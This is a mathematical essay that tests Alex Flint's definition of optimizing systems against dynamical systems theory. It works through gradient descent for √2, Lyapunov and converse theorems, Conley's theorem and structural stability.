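# Attractors, Basins and Stability Theory as a Basis for Defining Optimizing Systems

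## Optimizing systems and the basic terms of dynamics

An optimizing system is a system that ends up in one of a small set of states from a wide range of starting points, even if it is disturbed along the way. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposed the term for things as different as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, a tree growing to its full size, a crew building a house from a blueprint and a computer program calculating a square root. On Flint's account, we can recognize an optimizing system by watching how the whole system changes, without finding the part that does the optimizing.

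Mathematicians have studied this sort of behaviour for well over a century under other names. Dynamical systems theory is the study of how a system's state changes over time under a fixed rule. Stability theory is the branch concerned with whether a system stays near a state, or returns to it, after a disturbance. An *attractor* is a set of states that nearby states move towards. Flint equates an optimizing system with "a dynamical system with one or more attractors" in the essay's introduction, but later says only that the two ideas are very close.

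The definition of an optimizing system may not add anything to the statement that a system has an attractor. If it doesn't, every theorem about attractors is also a theorem about optimization, and a pendulum coming to rest is an optimizing system. If it does, the addition should have an exact form, but nobody has yet found one that the field accepts. The research group Dovetail, on its wiki page *Defining optimization*, lists simple attractors among the difficult cases for any formal definition, under the label "boring optimization".

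### Flint's definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that "has a tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations", called the target configuration set, from any configuration in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. If perturbed, the system "continues to exhibit this tendency with respect to the same target configuration set".

The target set has to be small relative to the basin, though Flint gives no numerical threshold. The set may have one member or many. A tree that loses a branch will grow into a different full-grown tree than it otherwise would have, but both trees belong to the target set.

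Two of Flint's negative examples clarify the third part. If someone moves one of several rolling billiard balls, the balls still eventually come to rest, but in a different arrangement. A satellite that is pushed follows a new orbit. Neither system has a set of configurations that it moves toward despite such disturbances.

Flint measures robustness by the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system and have it still tend toward its target, and by how large a disturbance it can absorb along each. A self-driving car may cope well with being moved to another part of the road but very badly with changes to a few critical bits in its memory. Every basin has an edge, which Flint calls its outer rim. Beyond the rim, the system no longer heads for its old target, and Flint says it "dies".

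### States, rules and basins

A *state* is a description of the system at one moment, complete enough to determine what comes next. Flint calls this a "configuration". The *state space* is the set of all possible states. For a ball on a curved track, the state is a position and a velocity, so the state space is a plane. The state space of a program that keeps revising one number is a line.

The *dynamics* is the rule that turns one state into later ones. It can be a differential equation, which gives the rate of change at every instant, or a map, which gives the next state from the present one. Most rules contain *parameters*, quantities that affect how the state changes but stay fixed themselves. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (Meyer, 2015) describes a fishery model in which the trout population is part of the state and the environment's carrying capacity is a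 parameter.

An *equilibrium* is a state that does not change under the dynamics. The definition does not specify how neighbouring states behave, so a pencil balanced on its point and a pencil lying on its side are both in equilibrium.

As a working definition, an *attractor* is a set of states that a system stays in once it is there, and that it approaches from every state close enough to the set. Mathematicians have several rival definitions, which disagree in awkward cases. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up there. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where surface water runs to the lowest point.

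The word "attractor" can mislead. In the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), John Milnor recalls talking to a group of evolutionary biologists who objected strongly to it because, to them, it implied a supernatural or goal-directed mechanism steering evolution. Milnor's answer was that the term only describes where typical paths go, and does not imply that any agency pulls them there.

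### The square root of two, worked through

Flint's first example is a program of a few lines that finds √2 by gradient descent, the method of repeatedly taking a small step downhill on some function. The function here is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from the current estimate, so each pass through the loop replaces

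x with x(1 − 0.004(x² − 2)).

That formula is the whole dynamics. The state is the current estimate and the step size is a parameter.

If the first guess is 1, the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates keep climbing towards 1.41421… Close to √2, each pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.984. This is slow (about 143 passes for each further decimal place) but reliable. Flint points out that one can use a debugger to overwrite the estimate while the program is running and still get √2 at the end. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

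Flint also writes that the initial estimate "can be any number whatsoever", and takes the set of starting configurations to include every number the computer can represent. A short calculation shows that this is too broad.

| Start | Next estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008, … | √2 |
| −0.1 | −0.1008, −0.1016, … | −√2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, … | stays at 0 |
| 15 | 1.62, … | √2 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30, … | −√2 |
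| 21.5 | −18.08, 5.42, … | √2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, −225, … | diverges |

The function has two lowest points, since −√2 also squares to 2. Each is an attractor, and the starting point determines which one the program reaches. A system with more than one attractor under the same dynamics is *multistable*. The definition allows a target set that contains both roots, in which case negative starting points are not failures. If the target set contains only √2, as Flint specifies, a small negative number lies outside the basin.

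Zero is an equilibrium, because the slope there is exactly zero, but an unstable one: an estimate very near zero moves away by about 0.8 per cent per pass, upwards if it is positive and downwards if it is negative. Zero is therefore part of the *basin boundary*, the set of states that have starts bound for different destinations arbitrarily close by. (The actual program is slightly worse off than the formula. It stops as soon as the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸, so any start within about a billionth of zero makes it halt at once and report something indistinguishable from zero.)

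The start at 20 ends at −√2, even though √2 is closer. The slope grows roughly as the cube of the estimate while the step size stays fixed, so from far out the program overshoots both the nearer root and zero. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, a study of gradient descent as a dynamical system in its own right, Hofmann (2026) solves this map up to a change of scale, and the solution gives exact thresholds. The estimate changes sign when x² exceeds 252, or beyond about 15.87, and grows without bound when x² exceeds 502, or beyond about 22.41. Between these thresholds, the basins alternate. Starts from 15.87 to about 21.00 flip sign once and end at −√2, starts from there to about 22.12 flip twice and return to √2, and each further band adds one more flip. Each band is roughly a fifth as wide as the one before, and the bands accumulate at 22.41. The points that separate them all land on zero after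 finitely many steps and stay there.

So even a one-line rule with two point attractors can have a basin made of infinitely many pieces. It is fair to call that basin broad, but it is not simply everything on one side of a line.

An estimate of 22.41 would jump to −22.41 and back forever. This is the outer rim in Flint's sense. Past it, every overshoot is larger than the last. An estimate that starts at 23 exceeds 45,000 in absolute value by the fourth step, and a few steps later the numbers are too big for Python and the program crashes. Inside the rim, every starting point reaches one of the two roots, except zero and the isolated points that land on zero.

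The rim comes from the stepping procedure, not the function. The square of its position is 2 + 1/(2 × step size), so it moves outward without limit as the steps get smaller. If the estimate moved downhill continuously instead of in steps, every positive start would reach √2 and every negative one −√2, and Flint's remark would be almost right.

### Three kinds of perturbation

"Despite perturbations" covers at least three different things, and the square-root program responds to them very differently. (For what follows, suppose the program has no stopping test and simply keeps looping.)

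A *state perturbation* is a single push that moves the system to another state without changing its dynamics. Flint's debugger does this. After the push, the system behaves as if it had started from the new state, so the outcome depends only on which basin that state is in. If the estimate is at √2, it returns there after an upward push of as much as 14.4, but a downward push of 1.5 carries it past zero and it goes to −√2. Meyer warns against judging resilience by the total width of a basin, because a basin may be enormous in one direction and narrow in another. The distance from the attractor to the nearest threshold can be a better guide. A small enough push, though, always leaves the system in the same basin. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of dynamical systems*, note that under their definition of a local attractor the basin is an open set, so all states close enough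 to a state in the basin are also in it.

A *persistent disturbance* acts on the system all the time. If something subtracts 0.001 from the estimate on every pass, the program settles at about 1.347 instead of 1.414, because there the correction on each pass exactly cancels the disturbance. If the disturbance is 0.005, it exceeds the correction everywhere between zero and √2, where the program never moves the estimate upwards by more than about 0.0044 in a pass. The estimate then drifts down through zero and comes to rest near −1.66, even though the program can recover from a single jump of 14. Whether a system withstands a persistent disturbance therefore can't be judged from the width of its basin. It depends on how strongly the dynamics opposes motion along the way out. Meyer similarly argues that when an ecosystem suffers repeated shocks, the steepness of the basin matters as well as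 its size.

A *change of dynamics* alters the rule itself or one of its parameters. Changing the step size is an example, since it leaves the current estimate and the function being minimized as they were. Raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.01 keeps both roots as attractors but shrinks the rim from 22.4 to about 7.2, so an estimate of 10 that used to be safe now diverges. Above 0.125, by Hofmann's analysis, √2 is no longer an attractor. It is still an equilibrium, but nearby estimates move away from it. At a step size of 0.13, the program ends up alternating forever between about 1.25 and 1.53, on either side of √2.

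Other fields make similar distinctions but agree less on the terms. Krakovská and colleagues collect twenty-two measures of resilience and classify each by whether it concerns changes to the initial condition, disturbances that vary in time, or changes of parameters; a few concern more than one. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, use "robustness" for withstanding uncertain or varying parameters and "resilience" for withstanding noise and outside disturbance. Flint's definition of robustness starts with perturbations of the system's state. A claim that a system is robust is therefore hard to assess without knowing which changes it is supposed to withstand.

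Whether something counts as a disturbance, a parameter or a state variable also depends on how one sets up the model. A constant push on the estimate is a persistent disturbance if one treats it as external, but one can equally write it into the rule as an extra term. Meyer does this with the equation x′ = μ + x − x³, where x′ is the rate of change of x and the constant push, μ, is a parameter. The equation has the same two-valley shape as the square-root problem. Meyer adds that one can always reclassify a parameter as a state variable that never changes.

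The choice of state matters for Flint's definition because Flint insists on describing the whole physical system. The state of the square-root program is then the arrangement of all the atoms in the computer, and the estimate is only a small part of it. Overwriting the step size in memory is therefore a single perturbation of the state, whereas it would be a change of dynamics if the state were the estimate alone.

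## Lyapunov functions and implied objectives, 1892 to 1978

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave stability an exact definition. He also devised a way to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations, which is to find a quantity that falls along every path and is lowest at the target. This quantity can naturally be read as the objective that the system is minimizing. Later mathematicians proved that such a quantity exists for every target that is stable in the right sense, so under this reading many systems have objectives, including a pendulum coming to rest.

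### Staying close and coming back

Write x(t) for the state at time t and x* for an equilibrium. The equilibrium is *Lyapunov stable* if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

|x(0) − x*| < δ implies |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

An equilibrium x* is *Lyapunov stable* if every path that starts close enough to x* stays as close to it as one likes. It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, every path that starts close enough converges to x*. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is Lyapunov stable because a small push gives a small swing, but it isn't asymptotically stable because the swing never dies out.

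It is easy to assume that a system which always comes back must also stay close on the way. A rule on a circle shows otherwise. Let θ be an angle that changes at the rate

θ′ = 1 − cos θ.

The rate is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so the state moves around the circle in one direction, slows as it approaches θ = 0, and converges there from every starting point. But a state that starts just past θ = 0 has to go nearly all the way round to get back, however close it starts. The point θ = 0 therefore attracts every state but is not Lyapunov stable.

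The same thing can happen in an ordinary plane. The online notes *Asymptotic Stability for Humans* give the equations of a system that R. È. Vinograd introduced in 1957. The origin is its only equilibrium and attracts the states around it, but some paths that start arbitrarily close to the origin travel a long way from it before returning.

Flint's wording allows the runner to count as an optimizing system. The target is a single state, the basin is the whole track, and the runner returns to the line after a push of any size. But a steady tailwind μ, however weak, raises the speed to 1 − cos θ + μ, which is positive everywhere, so the runner circles forever. The square-root program, by comparison, could withstand a weak persistent disturbance. Excluding cases like the runner requires Lyapunov stability as well as attraction. John Milnor deliberately left that stability requirement out of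 his later definition of an attractor.

### Energy and the damped pendulum

Lyapunov's *direct method* uses a function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state nearby. For a system x′ = f(x), V changes along a path at the rate ∇V(x) · f(x), which one can compute at each state without solving for the path. If this rate is never positive, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. If it is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

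The proof of stability starts with a sphere of radius ε around the equilibrium, on which the lowest value of V is m. Since V is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, there is a smaller ball around it, of radius δ, where V is below m. V never rises along a path, so if a path starts in the smaller ball, V stays below m and the path can't reach the sphere.

Take a pendulum with angle θ from the vertical, angular velocity ω and friction c > 0, in units that remove the other constants:

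θ′ = ω, ω′ = −sin θ − cω.

The damped pendulum's energy is E = ½ω² + 1 − cos θ, which is lowest when the pendulum hangs at rest. Differentiating along a path gives E′ = −cω². Friction reduces the energy whenever the pendulum moves, but at the end of each swing ω is zero, so the energy momentarily stops falling. The direct method therefore proves only that the hanging position is Lyapunov stable, even though the pendulum does come to rest.

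*LaSalle's invariance principle*, which Joseph LaSalle published in 1960, closes the gap. If a path stays in a closed and bounded region where V never rises, it approaches the largest set of states where V′ = 0 and which the dynamics never leaves. For the pendulum, V′ = 0 means ω = 0. At the end of a swing, ω′ is −sin θ, which isn't zero, so the pendulum starts moving again at once. It can remain at ω = 0 only if it is hanging straight down or balanced upright. Every path that starts with energy below 2, the energy of the upright position, therefore converges to the hanging position.

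A small change to the energy does the same job. Let

V = E + εω sin θ.

V falls at every state except the two equilibria when 0 < ε < 4c/(4 + c²). This makes V a *strict* Lyapunov function, while the energy is a non-strict one. Tomáš Bárta describes the same fix for the damped wave equation in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*.

Each permitted ε gives a different function V, and these functions rank some states differently than the energy does. For example, a pendulum swinging away from the bottom has the same energy as one at the same angle swinging back at the same speed, but V is higher for the one swinging away.

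### Targets with many states, or only some variables

The definitions also work for a target set if distance is measured to the nearest member of the set instead of to x*, and V is zero on the set and positive outside it. Flint's example of a full-grown tree requires this version because its target set has many members.

Dynamical systems theory studies attractors that operate along only some of a system's dimensions under the name *partial stability*. In 2020 Flint did not yet know whether the theory covered them. Lyapunov posed the problem, and Valentin Rumyantsev's 1957 work drew wide attention to it. By 2005, Vorotnikov's survey of the field, *Partial stability and control*, ran to fifty-one pages.

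When a system's state is split into a part x that matters and a part y that doesn't, stability in x alone can be defined in at least two ways, which differ in how they treat y. *Robust stabilization of discrete-time linear systems requires nonlinear dynamic feedback* (2026) uses a strong definition: if x starts within δ of zero, it stays within ε of zero, wherever y starts. This amounts to ordinary stability of the set of states with x = 0. *What ODE-Approximation Schemes of Time-Delay Systems Reveal about Lyapunov-Krasovskii Functionals* (2022) applies a weaker definition, named after Lyapunov and Rumyantsev, to differential equations. It requires only x to stay near the equilibrium, and only when both x and y start near it.

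The difference matters for Flint's examples. Consider

x′ = −yx, y′ = 0

near the equilibrium x = 0, y = 1. After a small push to both variables, y stays where the push left it, and x still shrinks to zero. The lenient definition is satisfied. But a push that makes y negative causes x to grow without limit, so the strong definition is not. The step size in the square-root program behaves like y. It has no tendency to return to 0.001 if someone overwrites it, but it can change a good deal before √2 stops attracting the estimate. On the lenient definition, then, one can treat the whole computer as the system, as Flint wants, without requiring every memory cell to recover.

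### Building V from the future

*Converse theorems* address whether every asymptotically stable target has a suitable V. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) traces their history. Lyapunov settled the linear case in his original monograph. In 1949, José Luis Massera proved the first general converse theorem for asymptotic stability, for rules that are fixed or periodic in time.

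Massera's idea was to add up the system's future distance from the target. Put the target at zero, and write φ(τ, x) for the state that the system reaches from x after a time τ. Then

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ,

where α is a suitable function that is zero at zero and positive elsewhere. As time passes, the part of the path already covered drops out of the integral, so V falls at the rate α(|x|).

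For x′ = −x, the path from x is xe^(−τ). Choosing α(s) = s² gives V = x²/2, and choosing α(s) = s⁴ gives V = x⁴/4. For x′ = −x³, the path approaches zero much more slowly, so the integral of the squared distance is infinite and α has to be flatter near zero. With α(s) = s⁴, the integral is x²/2. Most of the work in Massera's proof is showing that some α always makes the integral finite and smooth enough.

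Jaroslav Kurzweil and Massera strengthened the result in papers they submitted in 1955. Both obtained infinitely differentiable functions for continuous rules, under which several paths may leave the same state. Massera assumed that this doesn't happen, but Kurzweil allowed it and took the largest value of the integral over all the possible paths. In 1996 Yuandan Lin, Eduardo Sontag and Yuan Wang proved a converse theorem for target sets under rules that permit a range of velocities at each state, which is one way to represent an unknown disturbance.

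For Flint's purposes, the most useful result in Kellett's survey is that a smooth Lyapunov function exists exactly when the stability survives some persistent disturbance of the state and its velocity. The permitted disturbance is positive everywhere outside the target but may shrink to zero near it. If the target is closed and bounded and the rule is continuous, asymptotic stability guarantees that the system tolerates some such disturbance. Part of Flint's "despite perturbations" requirement therefore follows from asymptotic stability. Even a steady push that doesn't die away at the target, if it is small enough, leaves such a system near its target instead of sending it round the track like the runner. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the tolerated disturbance, which may be far too small to matter in practice.

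The same kind of integral can also locate the edge of a basin. Vladimir Zubov rescaled it so that V is zero at the target and tends to 1 at the basin's boundary. For example, x′ = −x + x³ has an attractor at zero and unstable equilibria at ±1, which bound its basin. The function V = x² is 0 at the attractor and reaches 1 at both boundary points. Zubov's method requires solving a partial differential equation, and in most cases nobody can write down the solution.

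### Conley's theorem

In 1978 Charles Conley published a theorem that, unlike Massera's integral, doesn't need a known target. *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Razvan, 2004) states it for every continuous flow on a compact metric space. A flow is a rule that one can run both forwards and backwards in time. A compact space is, roughly, bounded and includes its edges.

Conley began with trapping regions, whose boundaries paths cross only inward. Lewis (2025), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, uses a slightly looser condition, requiring that after some fixed time every path that started in the region is strictly inside it and stays there. The states still reachable from the region after arbitrarily long times form an attracting set A. Applying the same construction backwards in time to the states outside the region gives a repelling set R. For x′ = x(1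 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, the states above ½ form a trapping region, with A = {1} and R = {0}. All other states move away from R and toward A.

Conley also uses a notion of return that allows small jumps. A chain starting at x follows the dynamics for at least a time T, jumps by less than ε, follows the dynamics again for at least T, and so on. The state x is *chain recurrent* if, for every ε and every T, such a chain leads from x back to x. Two chain-recurrent states are equivalent if, again for every ε and T, chains lead from each to the other.

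By the theorem, a state is chain recurrent exactly when, for every attracting-repelling pair, it lies in A or in R. The theorem also guarantees a continuous function L, called a *complete Lyapunov function*, that falls strictly along the path of every state that is not chain recurrent. On the chain-recurrent states, L is constant within each equivalence class and takes different values on different classes. To construct L, one finds for each pair a function that is 0 on A, 1 on R and falls along paths from R to A, then adds these functions with shrinking weights. Norton proposed the theorem's name in *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (1995). Lewis has since constructed complete Lyapunov functions for a much larger class of systems, including continuous-time systems that can't be run backwards.

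The damped pendulum, with its energy capped at some level, has two chain-recurrent states, hanging and upright. Its energy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is already a complete Lyapunov function L. The energy's rate of change is zero for an instant at each turning point of the swing, but this is allowed because L only has to fall over every stretch of time away from those two states. Without friction, every state is chain recurrent because tiny jumps can gradually build up or stop a swing, so L must be constant.

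L is also constant on the runner's track. Every path converges to the same point, but a small jump across the finish line completes the lap, so every state on the track is chain recurrent.

### "It converges, so it is minimizing something"

The runner is a counterexample to this inference. Suppose that some continuous function never rises as the runner goes round. Its values just past the line and just before it are both close to its value on the line. If it fell in between, it would have to rise again, so it must be constant. The system therefore converges from every start without minimizing any nonconstant continuous quantity. Minimizing something doesn't imply convergence either. *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems* (2015) notes that even in two dimensions, a system with a strictly decreasing Lyapunov function can have paths that never settle on one state.

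If the target is asymptotically stable, the inference holds but isn't very informative, because so many functions qualify. Suppose two quantities decay independently, with x′ = −x and y′ = −y. Then x² + ky² is a strict Lyapunov function for any positive k. With k = 10, the state (0, 1) is ten times as bad as (1, 0), and with k = 0.1 it is a tenth as bad. The system's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one k over another. More generally, adding two Lyapunov functions produces another, as does applying to one any smooth increasing function that maps zero to zero. All strict Lyapunov functions have their minimum at the same state and rank states on the same path in the same order, but both facts can be found from the paths themselves.

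Complete Lyapunov functions have the same limitation. If the square-root program moved downhill continuously, √2 and −√2 would be separate attractors, and L would have to take different values at them. Either root could have the lower value, even though the function that the program was written to minimize is zero at both. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of Complete Lyapunov Functions with Prescribed Orbital Derivative*, prove that one can also choose in advance how fast L falls on any compact set that contains no chain-recurrent states.

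A *gradient system* moves at every state in the direction of steepest descent of some function. This is a more demanding sense of "minimizing" than having a quantity that falls, but Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) showed in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that, away from equilibria, it excludes no further systems. The steepest direction depends on how distance is measured, just as stretching a map in one direction changes where the steepest way down a hill points. Given a strict Lyapunov function, the theorem provides a way of measuring distance, a *Riemannian metric*, under which the system's motion is steepest descent on that function.

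At each state that isn't an equilibrium, V falls strictly along the direction of motion, while some other directions leave V unchanged. The construction makes the direction of motion perpendicular to all the directions that leave V unchanged. It then sets the unit of length along the direction of motion so that the squared length of the velocity equals the rate at which V falls. With this metric, steepest descent on V coincides with the motion. Lengths among the other directions can be chosen freely, so one Lyapunov function usually has many such metrics.

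The theorem can fail at equilibria. Bárta proves that if paths spiral into an equilibrium, meaning that the linearized rule there is invertible and has a non-real eigenvalue, then no twice-differentiable Lyapunov function has a metric of this kind that extends to the equilibrium. The damped pendulum meets this condition when c is below 2, which is when it overshoots the bottom. A lightly damped pendulum is therefore a gradient system away from its equilibria, but it can't be made into one at the bottom, where it comes to rest.

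The same physical process can have more than one objective. As heat spreads along a rod with its ends held at zero temperature, the total squared temperature and the total squared steepness of the temperature profile both fall. Bárta shows that the heat equation is steepest descent on either quantity, with a different measure of distance between profiles for each.

The fall in Massera's V doesn't explain why a system approaches its target. V is a sum over the path the system is going to take, so it falls because the system approaches the target. The pendulum's energy, by contrast, comes from mechanics rather than from the pendulum's paths, and the same formula works for every positive value of the friction. It also yields predictions without solving the equations. For instance, a pendulum that hangs at rest can't go over the top unless a push gives it an angular velocity above 2, whatever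 the friction. An objective of this sort is useful because it is simpler than the motion and still works when the dynamics change, and existence theorems guarantee neither property.

*Defining optimization* compares a related worry about definitions of optimization to the familiar point that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. Dovetail doesn't think the worry seriously threatens these definitions, but expects a good definition to resolve it. A definition that requires only that some Lyapunov function exist would not resolve it, because every asymptotically stable equilibrium has one.

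### Finding the functions

Knowing that V exists does not provide a formula for it, but for linear systems one is easy to find. For x′ = Ax, one can try V = xᵀPx and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P, where Q is any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Lyapunov's result, as Kellett states it, is that a solution P with positive eigenvalues exists if and only if the origin is asymptotically stable.

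Mildly nonlinear systems can already be awkward. In 2011 Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo published the example

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y.

Every path converges to the origin, and the Lyapunov function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves it, but no polynomial can be a Lyapunov function for this system. A path that starts at (k, k) passes through (e^(k−1), 1) at time ln k, so x becomes exponentially large before it shrinks. A Lyapunov function has to be lower at this later point. But a polynomial's value at (k, k) grows only as a power of k, while its value at (e^(k−1), 1) grows exponentially unless the polynomial doesn't depend on x when y = 1. Repeating the argument from other starting points shows that the polynomial can't depend on x anywhere. It would then be zero along the whole x-axis, but a Lyapunov function has to be positive at every state other than the origin.

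A year later Ahmadi proved that deciding whether the origin is asymptotically stable is strongly NP-hard for systems whose right-hand sides are homogeneous cubic polynomials. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. This limits any search for V, because a fast method that always found a checkable V when one existed would also decide stability.

Researchers have therefore turned to methods that often succeed but are not guaranteed to. *Sum-of-squares* programs use convex optimization to find a polynomial V, so they miss cases like the one above. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, instead trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to write down V as a formula. They made training examples by choosing a V and then constructing a system that it fits. The network did better than existing algorithms on polynomial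 systems and found new Lyapunov functions for non-polynomial ones.

*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) classes the transformer as a local search because it doesn't solve the discovery problem to global optimality. The paper instead represents a candidate V as a tree of symbols and searches the possible trees by branch and bound, which discards whole families of candidates once it can show that they contain nothing better. The search uses sampled paths of the system, and checking is a separate step.

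*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, November 2026) splits the task of constructing a Lyapunov function V in two. A language model proposes the form of V, drawing on what it has learned about earlier constructions, and a convex program then calculates the coefficients. Working forms found by a local search become further training data, which extends the method to systems that the model missed at first. SLyM outperformed the neural, sum-of-squares and generative methods it was compared with on every benchmark, but there is still no general method for constructing V.

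## Structural stability and changes to a system's own dynamics, 1937 to 1988

Lyapunov stability concerns what happens when a system's state is disturbed but its rule stays fixed. But nobody knows a real machine's rule exactly, and wear and temperature keep changing it. In 1937 the physicist Aleksandr Andronov and the mathematician Lev Pontryagin published a short note in French on systems whose qualitative behaviour stays the same under any small enough change to their equations. They called these systems *grossiers*, or "rough". The present name, *structural stability*, comes from a 1949 English translation directed by the mathematician Solomon Lefschetz. Pugh and Peixoto (2008), in *Structural stability*, think this well-chosen name helped the term spread far outside mathematics.

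### Equivalent systems and hyperbolic equilibria

Two systems are *topologically equivalent* if a continuous and continuously reversible deformation of the state space carries the paths of one onto the paths of the other and keeps their direction. A system is *structurally stable* if it is topologically equivalent to every system close enough to it. Andronov and Pontryagin also required that the deformation move each state only slightly, but later theorems showed that the same systems are structurally stable without this requirement.

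"Close" means that the rates of change and their first derivatives differ only slightly at every state. The derivatives matter because a very low ripple can still be very steep. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to the rule x′ = −x changes the rate by at most 0.001 but gives the system seven equilibria instead of one.

An equilibrium is *hyperbolic* if no eigenvalue of the linearized rule there has real part zero. These real parts are the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink. In one dimension, this means the slope of the rate isn't zero. A small change to the rule can't reverse the sign of a nonzero slope, so a hyperbolic equilibrium may move a little but goes on attracting or repelling as before. For a rule that works in steps, the absolute value of each eigenvalue must differ from 1. At √2 the square-root program multiplies errors by 0.984, so √2 is hyperbolic. At a step size of 0.125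 the multiplier reaches −1, so √2 is no longer hyperbolic, and at larger step sizes it stops attracting.

### The frictionless oscillator

Consider a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity y and friction c:

x′ = y, y′ = −x − cy.

Without friction, x² + y² never changes, so every path except the equilibrium is a circle around the origin. With any positive friction c, x² + y² falls at the rate 2cy² and every path approaches the origin. At c = 0.001 the swing takes about 220 cycles to shrink by half, and over a few cycles an observer could hardly tell the two systems apart. But a continuous deformation carries closed loops to closed loops, and the damped system has no closed loops, so the frictionless oscillator is not structurally stable. Its eigenvalues are ±i, with real part zero, whereas friction makes both real parts negative.

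Topological equivalence does not capture some differences that would matter to an engineer. For example, a lightly damped weight that overshoots many times is equivalent to a heavily damped one that returns slowly without overshooting.

Whether a system is structurally stable also depends on which changes one allows. Pugh and Peixoto give the example of a steadily rotating sphere, which is structurally stable among flows that preserve area but not among all flows. Similarly, the oscillator's loops near the origin survive any small change that still conserves some energy function, which excludes friction.

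### Surfaces and higher dimensions

Andronov and Pontryagin considered rules on a disc where paths cross the boundary inward. They announced that such a rule is structurally stable exactly when all its equilibria and closed orbits are hyperbolic and no path joins two saddles or leads from a saddle back to itself. (A *saddle* is an equilibrium that attracts along some directions and repels along others.) The frictionless pendulum violates both conditions. Closed orbits surround its hanging position, and if it has exactly the energy of the upright position, which is a saddle, it can fall from upright and swing all the way back. With friction, it loses energy on the way and can't return to upright.

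Henry DeBaggis published proofs in 1952, but they contained mistakes. The Brazilian engineer and mathematician Maurício Peixoto came across DeBaggis's article by chance (Sotomayor, 2019, *On Maurício M. Peixoto and the arrival of Structural Stability*). Maurício and Marília Peixoto published another proof in 1959.

In 1962 Maurício Peixoto extended the theorem to closed surfaces such as the sphere and the torus. On these surfaces, the conditions also exclude paths that keep returning near their starting points without closing up. Peixoto also proved that structurally stable flows are *dense* on every orientable closed surface, which means that an arbitrarily small change can make any structurally unstable flow stable. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems*, a set of lecture notes, stresses that this is a very strong result. It implies that a model on such a surface is structurally unstable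 only by coincidence, as when friction is exactly zero.

Stephen Smale at first speculated that structurally stable systems would also be dense in higher dimensions. In 1966 he found a region in the space of systems that contains no structurally stable system. He wrote in his survey *Differentiable dynamical systems* (1967) that density had seemed possible for some time but turned out to be false.

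In Smale's example, thin layers of states fill the space around an attractor, and all the states in a layer converge to one another. Some layers contain a periodic state and others don't, and the two kinds lie arbitrarily close together. A curve of states coming out of a saddle elsewhere bends so that it touches one layer and turns back. No small change to the rule removes the bend, but even the slightest change can move it from a layer with a periodic state to one without. A topological equivalence would have to preserve both the contact and the periodic state, so the system's topological type keeps changing as the rule varies.

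The failure occurs even in low dimensions. *Real analytic SL(n,R)-actions on closed manifolds* (2025) credits Williams with showing it for flows in three dimensions, and two dimensions are enough for invertible maps. Some families of systems have no stable members. *Characterisation of Stability for Interval Translation Maps* (2026) proves this for maps that cut an interval into pieces and slide each piece by a fixed amount.

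Jacob Palis and Smale conjectured in 1970 which systems are structurally stable in every dimension. They stated the conjecture for *diffeomorphisms*, which are smooth maps with smooth inverses, and it has two conditions:

- *Axiom A* concerns the nonwandering states. A state is nonwandering if every neighbourhood of it, however small, eventually overlaps its own future. Periodic states must be dense among the nonwandering ones, and at each nonwandering state the rule must contract some directions and expand the rest, both exponentially.
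- *Strong transversality* concerns the states that converge to one nonwandering state and those that emanate from another. Wherever these two sets meet, they must cross at an angle. This excludes the contact in Smale's example.

Joel Robbin and Clark Robinson proved in the 1970s that the two conditions are sufficient. Mañé (1987) completed the last step in *A proof of the C1 stability conjecture*, showing that structural stability implies Axiom A. (The journal volume is dated 1987, but Pugh and Peixoto give 1988.) Hu and Hayashi later completed the result for flows. The "C1" in the title refers to closeness in rates and first derivatives. Mañé pointed out that if closeness also included second derivatives, nobody knew whether a structurally stable diffeomorphism must have even one periodic state.

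Proofs that particular systems are structurally stable continue to appear. *Structural stability of the Jouanolou foliations in every degree* (2026) proves this for a well-known family of polynomial equations in two complex variables.

### Persistence of an attractor

Structural stability covers the whole pattern of paths, so one fragile spot anywhere is enough to lose it. Take

x′ = −x(x − 2)².

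Paths that start below 2 converge to 0, and those that start at or above 2 converge to 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so the equilibrium there isn't hyperbolic. Subtracting 0.02 from the rate removes that equilibrium, and every path then converges to a point near −0.005. The attractor at zero hardly moves, but its basin grows from a half-line to the whole line. Someone who cares only whether the system gets close to zero has no reason to call it fragile.

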